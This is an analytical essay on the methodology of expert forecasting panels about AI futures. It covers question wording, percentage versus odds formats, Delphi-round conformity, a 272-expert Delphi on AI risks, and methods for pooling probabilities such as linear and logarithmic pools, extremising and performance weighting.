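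The new wording asks for the probability that a panel will pick each scenario, but the paper describes the answers inconsistently. When presenting the results, Karger and colleagues explain that participants judged which scenario a panel would pick. In the introduction, they describe the same answers as the probability that the world will end up in each scenario. The two are close if respondents trust the panel. The difference matters more when the answers are combined with conditional forecasts, such as economic growth if AI progress is rapid. Weighting those forecasts by the scenario probabilities is valid only if both refer to the same event, and rapid progress is not quite the same event as a panel judging that progress was rapid.

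Karger and colleagues also showed respondents LEAP's preliminary averages, which were that 29.8% of panelists would choose slow progress, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. They correctly labelled these as vote shares. But someone certain of exactly that result should have given moderate progress a 100% chance of being the most common choice. Respondents who set their probabilities by starting from these shares would again have confused vote shares with probabilities. The survey also kept the sentence asking respondents which scenario best represents their views.

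LEAP also changed its approach. In April and May 2026, it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. This is a yes-or-no event, so the answer is a probability. The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is much tighter than a scenario, so judges will have less to argue about, though they may still recognise AGI some time after it arrives.

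In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AGI ever happening at 80%. The survey also asked what year it would happen, assuming it does, and the median answer was 2050. The institute's heading omits that assumption and gives 2050 as the median forecast. But an expert whose own answers were 80% and 2050 gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050. If she also gave the panel's median answer of a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming AGI happens, her overall chance by 2065 would be 60%, so the date at which her chance reaches 50% would fall between 2050 and 2065.

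This forecast may be impossible to score, because Karger and colleagues describe LEAP as a three-year survey and nobody knows who would count as a LEAP panelist in 2065. Referring to a panel still makes clear whose judgement respondents should imagine, but it is much less useful as a basis for prizes.

### Years, percentages and odds

Experts can give different answers to two questions about the same probability. In the survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some questions asked for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. Others asked for its chance of happening within 10, 25 and 50 years. A perfectly consistent expert's six answers would lie on a single curve. But the form of the question affected the answers to every prediction question, and the researchers found no clear guidance on which form was more accurate.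 A panel that asks for the probability of an event by 2030 should therefore be wary of comparing its results with those of a panel that asked for dates.

During the LEAP dispute, Yarrow cited a far larger effect from another of the institute's surveys. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds, a 750,000-fold difference.

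Yarrow's post doesn't mention who the respondents were. Both figures come from the institute's 2023 report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, and are estimates by members of the public. The 912 respondents were college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, as Williams notes. The institute surveyed them alongside a forecasting tournament with 89 superforecasters, whose median estimate of extinction was 1%, and 80 experts, whose median was 6%. The 1-in-15-million figure is not direct evidence about either of those groups.

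The odds came from a follow-up survey of the same sample. Researchers showed people ten events with their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), before asking them to complete "1 in X" for extinction. The median for extinction caused by AI fell just as steeply, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Because the survey both changed the format and added the examples, we can't tell how much each contributed. Finding out would take four versions of the question, using percentages and odds, each with and without the examples.

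An institute employee, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee guessed that it would be smaller among the tournament's forecasters, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect smaller than 750,000-fold could still be very large.

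One of the LEAP report's authors also objected to Yarrow's comparison, arguing that it shows how hard very low probabilities are to measure, not how sensitive survey answers are in general. This seems right for most scenario weights, since an expert who thinks rapid progress is 40% likely won't write 1 in a million just because the form uses odds. But an expert who considers a future very unlikely might write 1% on one form and 1 in 100,000 on another. If the scenarios include a remote catastrophe, that difference could be larger than any real disagreement between experts.

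Odds have practical drawbacks too. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Odds also make it hard to check that weights add up, since the agreed panel's 42.5%, 15% and 42.5% would become roughly 1 in 2.4, 1 in 6.7 and 1 in 2.4. Percentages are better for the main scenarios, perhaps with a reminder that 15% means 15 times out of 100. For a future that many experts put below 1%, a count out of a fixed large number, such as 100,000, avoids both the decimals of percentages and the changing denominators of odds.

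## Running the rounds without manufacturing agreement

Rowe and Wright's review of research on the Delphi method found that experts' answers usually draw closer together over the rounds. The experts may have learned from each other, or some may have just given way, and the final figures can look the same in both cases.

Take the split panel, whose members give rapid progress either 80% or 5%. Suppose the organisers show everyone the average, and each expert then moves 30% of the way towards it, only because she doesn't want to stand out. (The 30% is for illustration.)

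| | Five experts who expect rapid progress | The other five | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 80% | 5% | 42.5% | 75 points |
| Second round | 69% | 16% | 42.5% | 52.5 points |
| Third round | 61% | 24% | 42.5% | 37 points |

The average hasn't moved, so the panel's forecast is no better than before. But disagreement between experts has fallen from 58% of the total uncertainty to 14%, and the rest is each expert's own uncertainty. Anyone who saw only the third-round answers wouldn't know that disagreement had originally accounted for most of the uncertainty.

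Conformity can also shift the average. If the five who expect rapid progress stay at 80% and only the others give way, at the same rate, the average rises to 48% in the second round and 53% in the third. It has then moved ten points towards the five's view without their offering an argument. Helmer noticed in the 1960s that experts without strong convictions drifted towards the middle, but experts with strong convictions aren't necessarily right.

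### Feeding back averages or reasons

Rowe and Wright distinguish informational influence, in which people change their answers because they have learned something, from normative influence, in which they change them to fit in with the group. In a 1996 experiment, they had some participants answer again with no feedback, showed others the group's means and medians, and showed a third set other people's reasons but no averages.

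The participants who read reasons changed their forecasts less than the others, but their accuracy improved the most because their changes tended to be in the right direction. Participants in the other two conditions made larger changes that did not tend to make them more accurate. Rowe and Wright conclude that normative influence is stronger and informational influence is more useful. The results support the claim about usefulness better than the claim about strength. People who received no feedback also changed their answers a lot, and they had no group to conform to, so some of the movement between rounds may be people answering a hard question slightly differently the second time.

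Two earlier experiments found that giving panellists feedback was no better, or even worse, than just asking them again. Rowe and Wright are not surprised, since most experiments fed back only means or medians, from which an expert can learn that her estimate is unusual but not why it might be wrong. They recommend giving panellists the mean or median together with everyone's reasons.

Asking every expert for reasons departs from the classical rule, under which only those outside the interquartile range explain their answers. That rule collects no reasons from the split panel, and it gives a busy expert an incentive to move her answer inside the range to avoid explaining it. Rowe and Wright add that people who give the same number may have different reasons. They recommend asking everyone only tentatively, because researchers had not yet compared panels where everyone gives reasons with panels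 where only the outliers do.

The form of the feedback probably matters too. If the organisers report an average of 42.5%, all ten members of the split panel learn that their estimates are far from a figure none of them gave. A histogram of the experts' answers would show each member that four others agree with her and five don't. This should weaken the pull towards the middle, though it might also make people hold more firmly to their side's view. Experiments that fed back only means and medians can't show which effect is larger.

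Experts can also exchange reasons by talking. In the nominal group technique, they estimate privately, discuss their estimates, and then estimate privately again. Two of the studies Rowe and Wright cite found this more accurate than Delphi, three found no notable difference, and one found Delphi better. Talking makes it easier to clear up misunderstandings, but it may give too much weight to whoever speaks most or best.

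The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) follows a similar order. Experts answer privately, discuss why their answers differ, and answer privately again. The organisers then combine the final answers mathematically. The discussion helps experts share evidence and find misreadings of the question, and they don't have to agree at the end. This seems a sensible way to use discussion in a panel on AI futures, provided the organisers keep both sets of private answers.

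### Telling persuasion from conformity

The direction of the changes is one clue to whether experts are conforming or responding to evidence. If household robots suddenly became reliable, the news should raise both camps' probabilities of rapid progress. Conformity moves the camps towards each other instead. Convergence isn't conclusive, because two camps that each know something the other doesn't would also converge after an honest exchange. But conformity is the more likely explanation if the size of each expert's change depends only on how far she was from the average, and not on what she knows or which arguments she read.

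The best evidence that agreement is real is an expert's account of why she changed her answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) includes written comments from a three-round Delphi on the harms AI might cause. One panellist had rated schools and universities as minimally vulnerable to failures that arise when many AI systems interact. After reading the other comments, the panellist changed the rating to highly vulnerable, explaining that students, teachers and administrators all use AI tools, institutions differ widely in technical resources, and errors could spread from one tool to another.

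After reading the comments, another panellist still thought that companies deploying AI were extremely vulnerable, because a bank whose fraud detection failed would suffer even if its supplier was at fault. A third, discussing who is responsible for biased AI, called other panellists' argument "hand-waving" and explained why. All three were responding to arguments, whether or not they changed their answers. But the comments don't show how common this was, because the researchers chose excerpts partly for being concrete and clear, and people who change their answers just to fit in are unlikely to say so.

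Organisers could test for conformity more systematically by showing half the panel other members' reasons and the other half only the averages. A small separate group that answers again with no feedback would show how much answers change anyway. If the group that sees only averages converges as much as the group that reads reasons, the reasons probably aren't causing the convergence.

Experts who leave between rounds complicate all these comparisons. If two of the five who expect rapid progress drop out of the split panel, the average for rapid progress falls from 42.5% to 33%, although nobody has changed their mind. The organisers should measure change only among people who answered in both rounds, and report how those who left had answered.

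### When to stop

If a panel must continue until it agrees, the panels that disagree most go through the most rounds and so face the most pressure to agree. Rowe and Wright prefer to stop when answers stop changing, and usually after three rounds. The evidence for three rounds is thin. In one study accuracy rose until the fourth round, and in another it rose until the third and then fell. More people also drop out as rounds are added, and nobody knows whether those who leave are worse forecasters or just busier.

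In the AI Delphi, Saeri and colleagues prefilled each expert's earlier answers to save time in a long survey. Because keeping an answer took no effort, unchanged answers are weaker evidence that experts reconsidered the question and stood by their views. Asking them to confirm a few important answers would help.

Further rounds may also improve scenario weights less than dates. Rowe and Wright describe a 1984 experiment in which accuracy improved over the rounds for *when* an event would occur but not for *whether* it would, and scenario weights are mostly judgements about whether something will happen. In another experiment, from 1971, panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it, which is a reason to let experts skip subjects they don't know.

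### The 272-expert Delphi on AI risks

Saeri and colleagues applied that principle to 24 kinds of AI risk. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The team invited some, colleagues referred others, and some nominated themselves. The team ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

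For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Substantial harm could mean 1 to 99 casualties. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a less tangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. If several types of harm were possible, experts were to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, which publishes the study's charts.

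That instruction keeps the levels from overlapping, but there is still a gap between them. People who tested the survey thought $10 billion was too low a threshold for a financial catastrophe, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but kept the upper limit of the severe level at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level.

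Experts answered under two conditions. "Business as usual" assumes organisations and governments continue what they are doing and add no new measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The team kept the second description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

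Between rounds, the experts saw histograms, other people's comments and summaries of those comments. In the published example, on AI systems pursuing their own goals, an AI model wrote the summary, which kept both sides of the disagreement. It included one expert's prediction that by 2030 leading models could complete engineering tasks that take people 40 to 80 hours, enabling sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. It also included the opposing view that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm comes from human values built into the model. Experts could check the original comments below the summary.

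The comments also showed that some experts had interpreted the same question differently. One expert asked whether the harm from AI that works badly for some groups meant all of that harm, or only the harm beyond what existing methods would have caused. There was so much confusion about the welfare of AI systems that the team left those results out of its main figures. An organiser can remove this kind of disagreement by clarifying the question between rounds, without asking anyone to change their views.

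These are the averages for the five risks with the highest expected severity. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, a fault or an AI system's own aims.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Catastrophic harm, business as usual | 95% interval for the average | Catastrophic harm, pragmatic mitigations |
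|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five (the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment) and was at least 5% for all 24. The team compared each expert's answers under the two conditions and found a clear fall in expected severity for every risk, so a few optimists can't account for the drop. Experts seem to agree that mitigation would help, even though they disagree about how bad things could get.

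The panel also rated, on five-point scales, who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsible. Saeri and colleagues declared consensus on a rating if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% (according to the main text) or 50% (according to the supplement) were exactly on it. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of the difference may come from the scale, since nobody can choose a rating above the top one.

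They did not apply a consensus test to the probabilities of harm, reasoning that the usual thresholds don't suit answers spread over five levels. That is fair, but it leaves the study's most striking figures without a measure of agreement. In the discussion, they acknowledge that experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. Experts disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, including dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

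### The range behind 21.5%

The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities estimates how much the average answer might have differed with another group of similar experts. Saeri and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the experts' answers and seeing how much the average varies. The interval is not the range of expert opinion, and it does not contain 95% of the answers. With four times as many experts and the same mix of opinions, it would be about half as wide, though the experts would disagree just as much.

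The paper gives no figures for the range of individual answers or for how it changed between rounds, so a reader can't tell whether these experts' answers converged. The team has released its data, which should let others calculate both. The interval allows a rough estimate of the final spread. Its width of 9.5 points implies a standard error (the typical sampling error in the average) of about 2.4 points. Multiplying that by the square root of the number of experts gives the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically are from the average. There were at most about 120 experts, and perhaps 95 if this group dropped out at the same rate as the whole panel, so the standard deviation was about 24 to 27 points.

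That is larger than the average. Since nobody can answer below zero, most answers must have been fairly low and some very high. Suppose 90 experts answered 7% and 30 answered 65%. The average would be 21.5% and the interval would be almost the same as the published one, but three-quarters of the panel would have put the risk of catastrophe below 10%. A panel without distinct groups could give the same figures if answers became gradually less common from near zero to near 100%. In either case, by the variance formula used for the split panel, disagreement between experts would make up roughly a third to two-fifths of the total uncertainty.

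MIT's public web page on the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that 18 of the 24 risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. These figures are averages, so they do not show that most experts gave each of the 18 a probability that high, though a reader could easily conclude this. The paper itself is worded more carefully, and notes that the figures summarise belief and that small changes to the definitions of harm could move some risks across the 10% line.

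The charts don't recover the lost information. MIT FutureTech's heat map shows the average number of points at each level of harm, so a panel that agrees and one that is split could produce the same row. *Severity × Likelihood* reduces those averages further, to a severity score from 1 to 5 and the chance of substantial harm or worse. A forecast of certain substantial harm scores 3, and so does one split evenly between negligible and catastrophic harm. In the results, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weapons all score 3.49, although their chances of catastrophe range from 16.6% to 21.5%.

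One question does show how opinion varied across the whole panel, because all the experts saw all 24 risks and could choose the three that worried them most. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, compared with the 12.5% expected if people had chosen at random. The panel had some shared priorities, but no risk was chosen by a majority.

### When discussion doesn't close the gap

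Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that their Delphi could not. In this method, people with opposing views work together to find out why they differ and what evidence would change their minds. They have to engage with each other's case, which is more demanding than reading anonymous comments.

Attempts to bring AI forecasters to agreement have had discouraging results so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament combined forecasting with attempts at persuasion, yet the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1% and the experts' was 6%. The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration between forecasters who were worried about AI and others who were sceptical, but this didn't bring the two sides together either. The exercises were still useful, because people who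 have to act on the forecasts benefit from knowing that the disagreement persists after a serious exchange of arguments.

The results also raise a doubt about who was on the 272-expert panel. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that, in research on long-range forecasting, subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They chose specialists because generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. But people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and the panellists rated the risks closest to their own work. Even when the organisers run the rounds carefully, a panel can seem united because it includes few of the people who disagree. Rowe and Wright advise recruiting experts with varied backgrounds, and a panel on AI risk should probably include forecasters who doubt the danger.

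It is hard to judge from the published averages how far the two kinds of forecaster disagree. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, compared with 21.5% in the Delphi for dangerous capabilities alone. But Saeri and colleagues point out that a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths in the institute's tournament, whereas a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough in the Delphi. Much of the difference must come from these definitions.

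A summary can hide even the tournament's split. Saeri and colleagues report in their introduction that its forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The superforecasters' median for extinction from *any* cause was 1%, so 3% can't be their typical estimate for AI alone.

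## Combining the answers into one set of probabilities

After the last round, the organisers have scenario weights from every expert and usually want to publish a single set for the panel. Any sensible formula returns the experts' shared answer if they all agree, but when they disagree, the forecast depends partly on which formula is used. The table gives results for the split panel, and for the same panel after an eleventh expert joins the five who expect slow progress. The rounded percentages are for slow, moderate and rapid progress, in that order.

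| | Five against five | Six against five |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 42.5 / 15 / 42.5 | 46 / 15 / 39 |
| Logarithmic pool | 36 / 27 / 36 | 41 / 27 / 32 |
| Median for each scenario | 42.5 / 15 / 42.5 | 80 / 15 / 5 |

### The linear pool

In the linear pool, the panel's probability for a scenario is

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where *pᵢ* is the probability that expert *i* gives the scenario and *wᵢ* is that expert's influence. The influences add up to 1. Unless the organisers have a reason to favour someone, each of ten experts gets 0.1, and the result is the ordinary average.

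Averaging the probabilities suits a reader who can't tell which camp to trust. If one of the two camps is right about AI, and each is equally likely to be right, the chance of rapid progress is half of 80% plus half of 5%, which is 42.5%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends averaging to anyone who doesn't know which of two experts to believe.

One drawback of the linear pool is that it barely responds to differences between very low probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, while forecasts of 0.1% and 10% average 5.05%, even though one expert's probability is ten times lower. This limits the effect of a careless forecast, but it also means the average mostly ignores an expert who has good evidence for the lower probability.

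### Medians

If six experts give one set of weights and five give another, the median for each scenario is the larger group's weight, just as it would be if the other five had not answered. If one member of the larger group switched to the smaller group's weights, the medians would jump to 5%, 15% and 80%.

Here the medians add up to 100%, but if three experts answer 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the medians add up to only 90%. The organisers could rescale them to add up to 100%, but this fails if, for example, three experts are each certain of a different scenario, because all three medians are then zero.

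Murphy and colleagues give this as their reason for reporting averages on LEAP's scenario questions, although they report medians elsewhere. The 23% for rapid progress is therefore an average, whereas the forecast that AI will assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, for example, is a median. A few experts with very high answers could raise the 23% but would barely affect the 18%.

The mean and median can differ a lot. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, some researchers estimated the chance that, within 50 years, machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. According to Adamczewski, the mean was 25% and the median 10%.

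### The logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool uses the geometric mean. With ten experts of equal influence, the organisers multiply the ten probabilities for a scenario and take the tenth root. If influence varies, they instead raise each probability to the power of that expert's weight, *wᵢ*, and multiply the results. They do this for each scenario, then divide each result by the total so that the figures add up to 100%.

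On the evenly split panel, the geometric mean is √(0.80 × 0.05), or 0.20, for both slow and rapid progress, and 0.15 for moderate progress. Dividing each by their total of 0.55 gives pooled probabilities of 36% for slow, 27% for moderate and 36% for rapid progress. The pooled probability of moderate progress is therefore higher than the 15% that every expert gave it.

This happens because a geometric mean falls when the numbers it combines are far apart. The experts disagree about slow and rapid progress, so the pool lowers the probabilities of those two relative to the future they agree on. With more extreme camps, the effect can reverse the ranking. If half the panel answered 84/15/1 and the other half 1/15/84, the logarithmic pool would make moderate progress the most likely future, at 45%. A reader would take that as a forecast of moderate progress, although no one on the panel considered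 it the most likely future.

The usual argument for the logarithmic pool is that it averages evidence. The log odds of an event are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and each independent piece of evidence adds a positive or negative amount to them. For a yes-or-no question, averaging the experts' log odds gives the logarithmic pool. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two forecasters who put an event at 0.1% and 50%. The logarithmic pool gives about 3%, whereas the linear pool gives 25%. If the first forecaster has strong evidence, 3% is more sensible. But Adamczewski warns that this works only if extreme forecasts are justified, and they may just be overconfident.

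In a logarithmic pool, one expert can overrule everyone else by giving a scenario a probability of zero. Suppose a member of the slow camp changes her weights from 80/15/5 to 85/15/0. The linear pool for rapid progress falls from 42.5% to 42%. The logarithmic pool falls from 36% to zero because it multiplies the experts' probabilities together, even though five experts still think rapid progress is 80% likely.

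*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats this veto as an advantage because it lets every member block outcomes they detest. That makes sense when a group is choosing what to do, but in a forecast, detesting an outcome doesn't make it less likely, and a zero may only mean that the expert rounded down. *Distributed Bayesian Filtering using Logarithmic Opinion Pool for Dynamic Sensor Networks* (2017), which combines readings from sensors, avoids the veto by assuming that no probability is exactly zero.

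Adamczewski couldn't apply the geometric method to the survey of AI researchers, because for nearly every year many of the curves fitted to their answers gave values indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Replacing extreme answers with milder ones avoids this problem, but the choice of cut-off then has a huge effect on the result. On the split panel, replacing the one zero with 1% gives a pooled probability of 33% for rapid progress, and replacing it with one in a million gives 16%. Few people can reliably tell such small probabilities apart, and answers near zero can depend heavily on whether the form asks for percentages or odds.

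### Merging futures and learning from events

Suppose the organisers decide, after the survey, to report only whether progress will be moderate. Every expert gives 15% to "moderate" and 85% to "not moderate", so the logarithmic pool gives moderate progress 15%, down from 27% on the list of three futures. If the organisers merge slow and moderate progress instead, rapid progress falls from 36% to 31%. No expert has changed her mind in either case. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) give a similar example in *Opinion Pooling*, where two people both give "no rain" 50% but disagree about whether rain would be heavy or light. Their logarithmic pool for "no rain" is 52% if the list separates heavy from light rain, and 50% if it doesn't.

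The linear pool doesn't have this problem. Karger and colleagues report that the average economist gives moderate or rapid progress 61.4%, and they would get the same figure whether they added the two scenarios' probabilities for each economist before averaging or averaged first. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, add that this protects the result against manipulation, since nobody can change the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of outcomes. That holds only if the longer list doesn't change the experts' answers, and experiments on partition dependence suggest that it often does.

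When all the experts learn the same thing, the logarithmic pool gives the same result whether the organisers update the individual answers before combining them or update the combined answer. Averaging does not. Suppose that by 2029 everyone agrees that slow progress is no longer possible. Experts who had answered 80/15/5 now give rapid progress 25%, and those who had answered 5/15/80 give it 84%. The average of these new answers is 55%. But if the organisers take the old average of 42.5/15/42.5, remove slow progress and rescale, they get 74%. The logarithmic pool gives 57% both ways. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* proves that, under certain technical conditions, it is the only rule with this property.

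Elkin and Pettigrew defend the linear pool by arguing that news can change how much influence each expert deserves. Suppose two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday, one thinking it very likely and the other very unlikely. If they learn that it did win, the first has a better record and arguably deserves more influence today. A theorem Howard Raiffa published in 1968 gives the size of the change. Each expert's new influence is proportional to her old influence multiplied by the probability she gave to the news. In the split panel, the slow camp had given only a 20% chance that progress would *not* be slow, and the other camp had given 95%. Their combined influence therefore changes from 50% each to 17% and 83%. Averaging the updated answers with those figures gives 74%, the same as averaging first and then updating. This seems a good reply, though it means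 that organisers who start by giving experts equal influence can't keep it equal after important news.

Neither rule reliably preserves a shared belief that two events are unrelated. Suppose every expert thinks that the pace of AI progress has no bearing on whether governments sign an AI treaty. The slow camp gives the treaty a 20% chance and the rapid camp gives it 60%, so the linear pool gives it 40%. But the pooled probability of both rapid progress and a treaty is 24.5%, which implies a 58% chance of a treaty if progress is rapid. A reader would conclude that rapid progress makes a treaty more likely, which no expert believes. So a panel that wants conditional forecasts should ask experts for them directly instead of deriving them from pooled figures.

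No rule for combining probabilities has every desirable property. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula is consistent both when events are merged and when experts update on shared evidence, except the trivial one that copies one expert and ignores the rest. It also reports that Dennis Lindley, and Genest and Zidek in their classic review *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), objected to judging rules this way because a pooled forecast is nobody's belief and so needn't behave as one person's beliefs should. Their objection is fair if the figures only summarise opinion, but a minister who bases decisions on them is using them as beliefs.

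Elkin and Pettigrew score five ways of combining opinions against eight requirements. The only one that meets them all keeps every expert's probabilities as a set instead of averaging them. For the split panel, the set would contain 80/15/5 and 5/15/80. But this method cannot discount a poor forecaster, so a single extremist can stretch the panel's range for a scenario to anywhere from 1% to 99%.

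The linear pool is probably the best single summary for a panel on AI futures, because organisers often merge scenarios after a survey, some experts will answer zero, and raising a future's probability to 27% when every expert gave it 15% is hard to justify to a reader.

### Extremising

Some forecasters extremise a pooled probability, meaning they move it further from 50%. Suppose two experts start with even odds on an event, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that moves her to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had both would reach odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. The linear and logarithmic pools both stay at 70% because both experts gave that figure. Squaring the pooled odds gives the correct 84%.

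But if both experts had read the same report, the combined probability should be 70%, because getting 84% would mean counting the report twice. Whether the evidence is independent matters more as the panel grows. Ten experts at 70% would justify 99.98% if each had independent evidence, but only 70% if they had all read the same report.

Dietrich and List make the same distinction between private and shared evidence. If climate experts each use private evidence to move from a much lower probability to 90%, the group's probability should be above 90%. If they reach 90% by interpreting the same evidence in the same way, the group's probability should be 90%.

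A more formal argument for extremising is based on calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, show that linear pooling tends to increase the spread of a forecast, so averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one. One correction is to transform the average using an adjustable curve, but choosing the curve requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes, which a new panel on AI in 2030 doesn't have.

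Extremising can seriously distort the combined forecast of a divided panel. Suppose eight experts answer 80/15/5 and two answer 5/15/80. The linear pool is 65%, 15% and 20%. Squaring these and rescaling, a simple way to extremise three scenarios, gives 87%, 5% and 8%. Rapid progress falls from 20% to 8%, although two of the ten experts think it 80% likely, and moderate progress falls from 15% to 5%, although all ten experts gave it 15%.

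That would be reasonable if the eight had each found separate evidence of a slowdown. But both camps may have seen the same test scores and investment figures, with one extrapolating the trend and the other expecting it to hit a limit. Eight people who share an assumption don't provide eight independent reasons to believe it. The case for extremising is even weaker for final Delphi answers than for first-round ones, because by then the experts have read each other's reasons and share more evidence.

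### Giving better forecasters more influence

The linear pool can give some experts more influence than others, which can change the result a lot. If the slow camp has 75% of the influence and the rapid camp 25%, the split panel's forecast becomes 61%, 15% and 24%.

Roger Cooke's Classical Model is the best-known way to set experts' influence by their performance. Besides the questions of interest, experts answer calibration questions whose true answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess and a range. One score measures how well the true values fit the expert's ranges. Another measures how informative the ranges are, because an expert could capture the true values simply by giving very wide ranges. The two scores are multiplied to determine the expert's influence, which very poor scores can reduce to zero. TU Delft's course page *3.5.1 Averaging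 quantiles* explains that the model then averages the experts' whole distributions.

Good calibration questions for AI futures are scarce. Questions about past progress don't work well because experts may remember the answers. Questions about next year's test scores resolve quickly, but someone who forecasts scores well may still misjudge when AI will outcompete every software engineer. Questions that closely resemble the real one, which is about AI in 2030, mostly won't resolve until around then.

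A short test also measures skill badly. Suppose one expert gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right in the long run and another gets 60%. On five questions, the weaker expert will score higher about a quarter of the time and tie another quarter of the time. This helps explain why a simple average often beats more sophisticated weighting, which researchers call the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, attributes much of the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights. It includes the simple average among its recommendations for when past data are limited, as they are for most AI panels.

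Each expert's influence has to be the same across all the scenarios. Dietrich and List show that if experts get more influence only on the scenarios they know best, the combined probabilities may not add up to 100%. For example, if the slow camp has 60% of the influence on slow progress and 50% on the other two futures, the panel's figures are 50%, 15% and 42.5%, which add up to 107.5%.

### Averaging forecasts of a quantity

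Panels also forecast quantities, such as economic growth, and organisers can average these forecasts in two ways. They can take a growth rate and average the probabilities that experts give to growth below it. This method, called averaging distributions, is the linear pool again. Or they can take a probability, such as 10%, find the growth rate that each expert thinks growth has a 10% chance of falling below, and average those rates, which are called quantiles.

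Suppose half a panel of economists expects growth of about 2% in some future year and the other half expects about 6%. Each economist's forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

| | Economists who expect 2% | Economists who expect 6% | Averaging quantiles | Averaging distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of growth below | 1.4% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
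| 10% chance of growth above | 2.6% | 6.6% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| Chance of growth between 3% and 5% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 2% |

Averaging quantiles gives a single bell curve centred on 4%. This curve makes growth between 3% and 5% almost certain, although every economist considers that very unlikely. Averaging distributions gives two peaks, at about 2% and 6%. Both results have a mean of 4%, so a report that gave only the mean would hide the difference.

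*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains why the second peak disappears. If the experts' curves have the same basic shape, averaging quantiles produces another curve of that shape between them. Averaging distributions doesn't always produce two peaks. With two equal groups and bell curves of equal width, it does so only when the centres are more than two standard deviations (one percentage point here) apart.

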